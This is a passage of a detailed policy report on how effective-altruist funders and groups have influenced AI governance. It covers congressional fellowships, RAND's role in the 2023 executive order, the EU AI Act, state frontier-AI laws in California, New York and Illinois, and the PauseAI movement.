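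Compliance has been poor. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, testified about it to a House committee during the pandemic (*POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*). About 14% of the 442 reports that Senate fellows filed between 2016 and 2018 did not name the payer, and the House at that time kept no records of fellows. One Senate fellow had named a scientific association as the payer when an engineers' industry group had paid the salary. A form that named only Horizon would likewise leave out Horizon's donors.

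### Politico's findings and the replies

Politico found Horizon fellows who were well placed to influence AI law. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

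Politico took many of the placements from Horizon's public website, and Open Philanthropy had itself published a list of fellows and their hosts. Fortune (2023) therefore went too far in summarising the story as an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The money was harder to follow, because Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on fellows since the first $3 million. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget Open Philanthropy still supplied. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that the arrangement was meant to hide where the fellows came from, and called for full disclosure.

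Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to his organisation until they could set up their own legal entity. He said that even then, Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing anyone. Zwetsloot said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. He also told the Chronicle that Horizon turns away donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

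The denial about screening is hard to reconcile with how the programme began. Open Philanthropy advertised it on the EA Forum in 2021 with the stated aim of expanding the community of people working on areas of American policy that overlapped with the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". The organisers, posting as Technology Policy Fellowship, wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support fellows who shared the funder's focus on the long term. A document from August 2022 still invited candidates with an interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The organisers therefore probably favoured sympathisers in the first classes. These statements are weaker evidence about later classes, which Horizon chose as an independent organisation.

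Stretton also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, so fellows paid with his money might write rules for companies he had backed. Levine denied that anyone involved was acting for financial gain, and Moskovitz promised to put any return on Anthropic into philanthropy. They answered the charge of greed but not all of Stretton's objection, because he thinks fellows should avoid any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests, even if the funder has no money at stake. But if Congress applied Stretton's standard strictly, a scientific society could not sponsor a fellow who worked on science funding, and the fellows with the most useful knowledge would often have to stay out of the discussion.

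Fellowships of this kind are common. TechCongress sent 16 fellows to Congress in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026), and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a group of congressional AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Congress accepts staff paid by outside organisations largely because it employs few technical experts. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

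### Placement, access and a changed text

Critics of the fellowship use "influence" to mean three different things. The first is placement, which means only that a sponsored person has a job in an office. The second is access, which means that person gets to brief or advise decision-makers. The third and most important is a changed text, meaning a bill, order or law that would have read differently without the sponsored person. Placement makes access more likely and access makes a changed text more likely, but many staff members give advice that nobody takes.

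Politico proved that Horizon fellows had been placed in policy jobs. It also had decent evidence that they had access to policymaking. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that it expected fellows to help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Politico wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", but it did not identify a provision that any of them wrote.

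Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's fellow dealt mostly with biotechnology, according to the senator's spokesperson, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip-making. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised his fellow. Offices have a reason to play down the role of outsiders, so these answers do not prove that the fellows had no influence. But Sam Altman had also urged Congress to license advanced AI, so a senator who had heard him could have got the idea without a fellow.

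In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also written letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final version.

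Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Here too, the evidence does not establish that a fellow changed the text. Many effective altruists support export controls on chips, but so do national security hawks, and Banks, a Republican worried about China's army, had his own reasons to propose the bill. It also fit poorly with the theory that effective altruists want to halt AI, since it would have left American developers with more chips.

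The Examiner's article contains some evidence against its headline. A source close to Horizon said the fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are sceptical of both. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing burdensome regulation. The source may have wanted to protect Horizon, but the essays are public. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

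### RAND and the executive order of 2023

There is better evidence that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government, changed the text of a policy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. Politico called him a luminary of effective altruism. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

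That April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in Biden's White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not yet final. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

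In October 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action he expected from the White House within days. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Among other things, it required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests.

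Matheny's remark is the best evidence that anyone in this network affected an official text. He was in a position to know, but he was a chief executive describing his organisation's achievements to his own staff, and "informed" could refer to a very small contribution. The order made companies disclose information, the mildest of the measures proposed for frontier AI, but did not create the licences that both Matheny and Alstott had recommended. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

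A RAND spokesman told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Even if that is true, the funder can still have a good deal of power. Matheny had worked on AI for years and Open Philanthropy could see that they agreed, so it had no need to tell him what to think. Its grants let him hire more people and do more research. Without them, he would probably have given the White House similar advice, but with less research to support it.

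### How much money was involved

The grants in these two investigations differ greatly in size and purpose.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Safety work |
| By 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the think tank |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further funding |
| 2022 | Horizon's first fellows | nearly $3 million | Fellowships |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group | $5.2 million | General support |
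| 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity research |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Support, through Good Ventures |

The listed grants total roughly $160 million, and CSET received about three-fifths of that. The list is incomplete. For example, it leaves out several grants to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. One grant there went specifically to Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had opened in the capital within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

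Critics have quoted much larger totals. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described a network of congressional and agency staff "financed by hundreds of millions of EA dollars". That figure is low for everything effective altruist donors have spent on AI, since Coefficient Giving alone now commits that much in a year, but it is far too high for government staff. Horizon, which pays most of the fellows at issue, received $30.1 million from all its funders in three years, and some of that paid for people in think tanks. A total that also includes technical research, university centres and biosecurity is a poor measure of spending on congressional staff.

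None of the grants in the table paid for a campaign to pause AI. That fits with the decision of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, not to campaign for one. Licensing, the measure that Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted most visibly in 2023, would have allowed development to continue, though critics suspected regulatory capture.

### Whether distant risks displaced present harms

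Other AI experts complained most often about where lawmakers' attention was going. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, where AI was already doing harm. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once before it lost interest. If so, the time senators spend on hypothetical bioweapons leaves less for problems such as software that wrongly rejects people for jobs.

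RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasise the harms of existing systems. Zwetsloot cited Horizon fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity. These replies show that the organisations do both kinds of work, but they do not answer Venkatasubramanian's point, which was about Congress's limited time.

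His prediction has not held up well. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. In 2025 Congress addressed a present harm by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, but it has never passed a licensing law for frontier AI. Still, nobody can say what Congress would have done if the catastrophic risks had received less publicity. Raji was right about the imbalance in organisation. Civil rights groups held their own briefing in September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but they had far less money than Open Philanthropy.

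### Britain

People worried about catastrophic risk seem to have had more access in London than in Washington. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair a new government taskforce on frontier AI with an initial £100 million budget. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it named none of them and gave no figures.

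Even if that description was accurate, the access produced no binding rules. In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. It committed its signatories to cooperate on research but did not require any company to obtain a licence, submit to an audit or stop training. The taskforce became a permanent institute that tests models, which gave the British government new capabilities without imposing new requirements on developers.

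### The European Union

In Brussels, the text of the AI Act did change before the EU adopted it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal would have regulated AI by use, with strict duties for systems that screen job applicants, for example, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Act adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

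The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, had been lobbying for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. Companies opposed this, and OpenAI argued in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly out of concern for European developers, but the negotiators kept the binding rules.

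This makes the EU the clearest case of legislation moving in the direction a group close to effective altruism wanted. How much the group contributed is uncertain. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, and legislators could hardly have ignored such models after that. The demand also had supporters with very different motives. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, who had just rejected the pause letter for its longtermism, joined other researchers in urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI because of the harm it was already doing.

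## State bills on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

By 2024 many people who wanted binding rules for frontier AI had turned from Congress to the states. That February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. Effective altruist involvement in this bill is much easier to document than in anything the Washington fellows worked on, because one of its official sponsors was the lobbying arm of a group that Open Philanthropy had funded.

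### The sponsors and their money

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that propose it or help write and promote it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Only the first has clear ties to effective altruism. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that campaigns for guaranteed income and against corporate monopolies. Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions.

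Open Philanthropy followed its 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety with $4 million in April 2023 and $1.9 million that October, bringing the total to about $11 million. It called the October grant an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations, in *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). Wiener introduced SB 1047 four months later. The money probably helped to keep the centre running while its lobbyists worked on the bill, but Open Philanthropy had decided to end its support before the bill was introduced.

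Wiener got the idea at "AI salons" in San Francisco, according to a New York Times report that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Alexander, who favoured the bill, wrote that much of its detail came from the three sponsors. An opponent, writing in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, also said the Center for AI Safety helped draft it. Since the two sides agree on this, a group with effective altruist funding almost certainly helped shape the text.

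The bill's other supporters had little to do with effective altruism. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the EA Forum, reproduces a press release from the sponsors that lists the California Federation of Labor Unions, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the campaign group ParentsTogether and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, as supporters. The release also lists over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, some of which were lobbying against the bill.

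### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The operations threshold was ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The bill also applied to anyone who further trained such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024 an Assembly committee noted that no known model was yet advanced enough to qualify.

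The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer was not responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

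Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The protocol had to state when the developer would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

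If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the state could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $300 million, the limits would be $30 million and $90 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

### The amendments and the companies

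Legislators changed the bill considerably before the final vote. An early version exempted developers from most duties if they could show, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist, and said the bill therefore prevented companies from training frontier models at all. The Chamber was right about testing but wrong about training, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it met the duties. In June the committee abolished the exemption. It also narrowed the shutdown rule, which had alarmed people who publish open models, to cover only the copies a developer controls.

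In July Anthropic asked legislators to punish companies only after their conduct had led to harm, and to drop plans for a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators met many of its requests in August. They removed the division and the penalty for perjury, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of the "reasonable assurance" in earlier drafts. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*.

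Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this was its real objection and asked whether the company would support the same bill if Congress passed it. He also thought OpenAI's opposition refuted the theory that SB 1047 was regulatory capture, designed to give large AI companies a monopoly. The opposition is good evidence against that theory. A company can oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more, but the bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them.

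Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters opposing it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024). California included a narrower version of those protections in the law it passed a year later.

### The veto

The Senate had approved an early version 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then agreed to it 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

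Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to regulate without Congress. He did not mention a pause or effective altruism.

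In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz did not believe that the governor had really found the bill too narrow, and pointed to the heavy lobbying against it. The law Newsom signed in 2025 supports this suspicion, because it also selects models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, regardless of whether they are used for anything sensitive. It differs most from SB 1047 in what it requires of companies, so the severity of those duties probably mattered more to him than how the bill determined which models to cover.

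### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts, and in June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored SB 53, along with a new group, Secure AI Project. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, had worked at Open Philanthropy and run the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund.

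Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish basic facts about it on release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and summarise their risk assessments. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger.

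Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that they dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for companies that must publish a framework, and the publicity from a violation might well cost them more.

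The coalition behind the bill was again broad. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists supporters including the Service Employees International Union in California, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the University of California. Anthropic also supported the bill, as did Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which have both received money from effective altruist donors. The listed opponents were all business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

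### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker in a similar way. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

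Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, a measure that California had given up. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026). In most other ways it resembles the California and New York laws (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026), and its maximum fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

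| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | In force | Backers linked to effective altruism | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | Never (vetoed) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Unions, artists, women's and parents' groups, Musk; Anthropic, cautiously |
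| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | Secure AI Project, Redwood Research, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Unions, child-safety groups, Anthropic |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Not established | Encode, parents' groups |
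| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much as in SB 53, plus yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 | Not established | Legislators of both parties |

The New York and Illinois laws both borrow heavily from SB 53, so its sponsors influenced them at least indirectly. The three laws also matter well beyond their own states because companies release the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. Before signing the Illinois law, Pritzker said Congress should pass similar legislation (Springfield Business Journal). The companies' trade groups also want national rules, but many want those rules to replace the state laws.

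California legislators returned to auditing with SB 813 and AB 1405, which they introduced in 2025 and took up again in 2026. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. Neither bill would have stopped anyone from training a model. The bills address a real weakness of compulsory audits, since few people are qualified to conduct them and the companies being audited usually pay for them. But the legal defence in SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

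### Are these laws a first step towards a pause?

Opponents of SB 1047 often described it as a threat to AI development. The Chamber of Commerce said the bill would prevent the training of frontier models, and Pirate Wires predicted "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI". Other critics see even mild laws as a first step toward a pause.

None of the bills pauses AI development. SB 1047 expressly allowed a developer to keep training and evaluating a model that was too dangerous to release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill neither created a licensing system nor banned AI above a certain amount of computing power. SB 53 is milder. A company may publish its transparency report on the day it launches the model, and no official has to approve the report or the model. The New York and Illinois laws take the same approach. The auditors in Illinois check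 a company's compliance but do not decide whether it may continue development.

The prediction about open models was more plausible. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot take them back. SB 1047 would still have required the company to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies did not cause a catastrophe, unless the modifications were very expensive, so some companies might have stopped publishing their most capable models. That would have seriously restricted how they released AI, but they could have kept developing it.

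SB 53 has one connection to a pause, through the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. If a company's framework commits it to pausing training under certain conditions, and it keeps training when those conditions are met, the state can fine it. The law thus gives some legal force to conditional pauses, which Holden Karnofsky favoured. That force is weak because the fine is small and the company can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

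The sponsors denied that they wanted to hold back AI. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said SB 1047 could prevent serious harm "without compromising our ability to innovate". Nathan Calvin of Encode said SB 53 showed that Californians did not have to choose between innovation and safety. These statements are weak evidence of the sponsors' aims, because a sponsor who hoped for a pause would have had good reason not to say so while the bill was before the legislature.

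Some supporters did want more. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported SB 53. So did the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that has proposed a treaty to halt training if AI comes close to escaping human control. Yoshua Bengio and Musk signed the pause letter and later backed SB 1047. When OpenAI opposed that bill, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute publicly asked the company to explain how it wanted the government to regulate AI. The Senate's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53 does not include PauseAI. The critics are right that people who want a pause often support these laws, but unions and children's groups supported them for other reasons, and Anthropic supported them while training frontier models.

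A law can also make a pause easier without anyone intending it. SB 1047 would have given California two tools that any pause would need: a record of who was buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the ability to shut the training down. David Manheim had argued in 2023 that governments should track computing power for a similar reason. SB 53 contains neither tool, but it gives the state information about dangers that could persuade legislators that a pause is or isn't necessary.

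So far these bills don't fit the theory that regulation is moving steadily towards a pause. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and New York removed its ban on dangerous releases before the act became law. Illinois has brought back audits, but not the release ban. But two years is a short time, and a disaster could change the politics quickly. Moderate laws may also make a pause less likely, because voters who believe the government is handling the problem have less reason to demand anything stronger.

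### Disagreement over how much to concede

Effective altruists argued more about how far California's frontier AI bill could be weakened and still be worth passing than about whether the state should regulate at all. In July 2024, for example, Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the bill, which the Center for AI Safety had sponsored, even though several of the company's founders had close ties to the movement. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state should let companies choose their own and hold them liable if they chose badly and a catastrophe followed. But liability can deter a company only up to the value of its assets. If an engineered pandemic killed a million people, no AI developer could pay for the damage, and a company that knows this will spend too little on preventing it.

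SB 53 raised a similar tension. Its sponsors told legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. That was a good argument for passing the bill, but to somebody who expects a catastrophe within a few years, it comes close to admitting that the law will change very little. Supporters could reply that companies keep up voluntary practices only while they find them convenient, and that incident reports would supply evidence for stricter rules later.

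Manheim seems to have accepted something like that reply. Two years after he proposed national bans on unreviewed models, his organisation, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, supported SB 53, which requires no review of models before release. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had fought for the stronger bill, is not on the Senate's list of SB 53's sponsors and supporters, though this does not show that it objected.

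## PauseAI and its break with effective altruism

PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful AI models, which none of the state laws does. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Of the groups described so far, PauseAI most closely fits critics' claim that effective altruists want to halt AI. But Holly Elmore, who runs its American counterpart, no longer considers herself an effective altruist and says the movement's largest funder turned her away.

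### One name, two organisations

Meindertsma began PauseAI with a server on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers held weekly calls. Only a handful of people came to the first protest. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation behind the international organisation, PauseAI Global, to February 2024. The foundation's three board members, Meindertsma, Michiel van den Ingh and Otto Barten, are unpaid. Barten also founded the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that supported California's SB 53. PauseAI Global changed its leadership in December 2025. Its chief executive is now Maxime Fournes, who worked in machine learning for about ten years and then spent two years building up the French branch without pay.

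According to PauseAI, its national groups typically have their own legal entities and set their own strategy. Elmore founded PauseAI US on that basis after working as an individual organiser. The two organisations have since fallen out, and a post on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, was headlined *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One commenter there suggested that a funder could offer Elmore a deal to hand the name to the international organisation.

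Elmore's public manner had already caused trouble for both organisations. In mid-2026 an AI policy advocate complained that she had repeatedly made personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and that neither organisation would stand up to her. A PauseAI US employee defended her, saying it was right to confront people who join AI companies while believing the companies may destroy humanity. Another reader went through her posts on X and concluded that having someone like her around was probably useful. The complaint mattered to PauseAI Global because few outsiders can tell two groups called PauseAI apart.

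### The treaty

PauseAI (2024) proposed combining a pause with licensing. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, and again to release it. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers could not train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters, used over 10²⁵ operations in training or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Specialised systems, such as those that detect cancer in scans, would be exempt.

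Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, monitoring electricity use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. A later version of the proposal, which AI for Less Suffering quotes, would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman AI, even a safe one. The countries might object, for example, to the values its developers had given it.

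In the February 2025 version of its text, PauseAI (2025) asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The pause would still be indefinite, because the condition has no deadline. In the 2024 version, PauseAI accepted that controlling such systems might be impossible, in which case nobody should ever be allowed to train them.

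In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI also conceded a point Matthew Barnett had made in arguing against pauses the year before: as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model may one day cost only a few thousand dollars to train. PauseAI therefore suggested considering limits on hardware improvements and a ban on publishing some algorithms, with methods like those governments use against illegal pornography. Barnett thought measures of this kind would lead towards a police state. PauseAI did not explain how a government would recognise a forbidden algorithm or keep researchers from sharing it privately.

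PauseAI seems to have changed its position on countries acting alone. Its 2024 text said that individual countries could and should pause immediately, and named the United States and California. In 2026 the leaders of PauseAI Global wrote that they ask for a binding international treaty and never for a unilateral pause. The newer position is easier to defend against the charge that a pause would give China the lead, but it leaves a single government with less to do on its own.

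### Protests, lobbying and PauseCon

PauseAI's best-known method is the street protest. The group lists demonstrations at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march that the British branch organised in February 2026 with groups that campaign on AI's present harms. About 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other companies. This was very small by the standards of London marches, but PauseAI calls it the largest AI safety protest so far.

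Volunteers also hand out leaflets, start local groups and write to politicians. The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. PauseAI US describes its work as building a grassroots movement and lobbying lawmakers. In 2025, according to PauseAI, American volunteers were among those who asked senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A vote that lopsided had many causes, so it is weak evidence of the volunteers' influence.

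The British branch has a better claim to have changed something. It persuaded 60 parliamentarians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. *Time*, which reported the letter, also established that the company had not given the British government's AI institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned this anyway, but it was specifically what the campaigners had asked for.

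Both organisations hold training conferences called PauseCon. In February 2026 PauseAI Global brought about eighty people from fifteen countries to Brussels for one, alongside an event at the European Parliament that eight MEPs attended. PauseAI US held a PauseCon in Washington the same year and arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty volunteers, whose first request was a treaty. It taught them to be polite, to follow the law scrupulously and to say frankly what they feared. One participant, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noticed that this advice seemed at odds with Elmore's praise of "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in her talk. He found the group's platform more reasonable than he had expected from arguments online.

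Membership figures are imprecise because the groups count different things. PauseAI reported over 600 members in 2025. In 2026 PauseAI Global claimed thousands of supporters and volunteers, more than fifteen national groups and about 200 applications to volunteer each month, while its French branch had just over a hundred paying members. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and hoped to reach 75 by the end of the year.

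### Elmore's complaint

Elmore spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism, first at Harvard and later while working for Rethink Priorities. She left that job to campaign for a pause, a cause she had defended in the EA Forum's 2023 debate. Around the end of 2025 she returned to the forum to explain why she had given up on its readers. She wrote that effective altruists had refused to come to her protests and then cited the protests' small size as a reason to dismiss both the pause and her way of campaigning for it. She thought they demanded rigorous evidence from her so that they could avoid deciding whether she was right.

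In her account, the movement used to admire people who did unglamorous work to help others, and now it admires people who work at AI companies. She expected it to split into a wing that supports the industry and a wing that campaigns against it. "PauseAI is not an EA organization", she wrote, describing it as a coalition of anybody who thinks a pause would be good.

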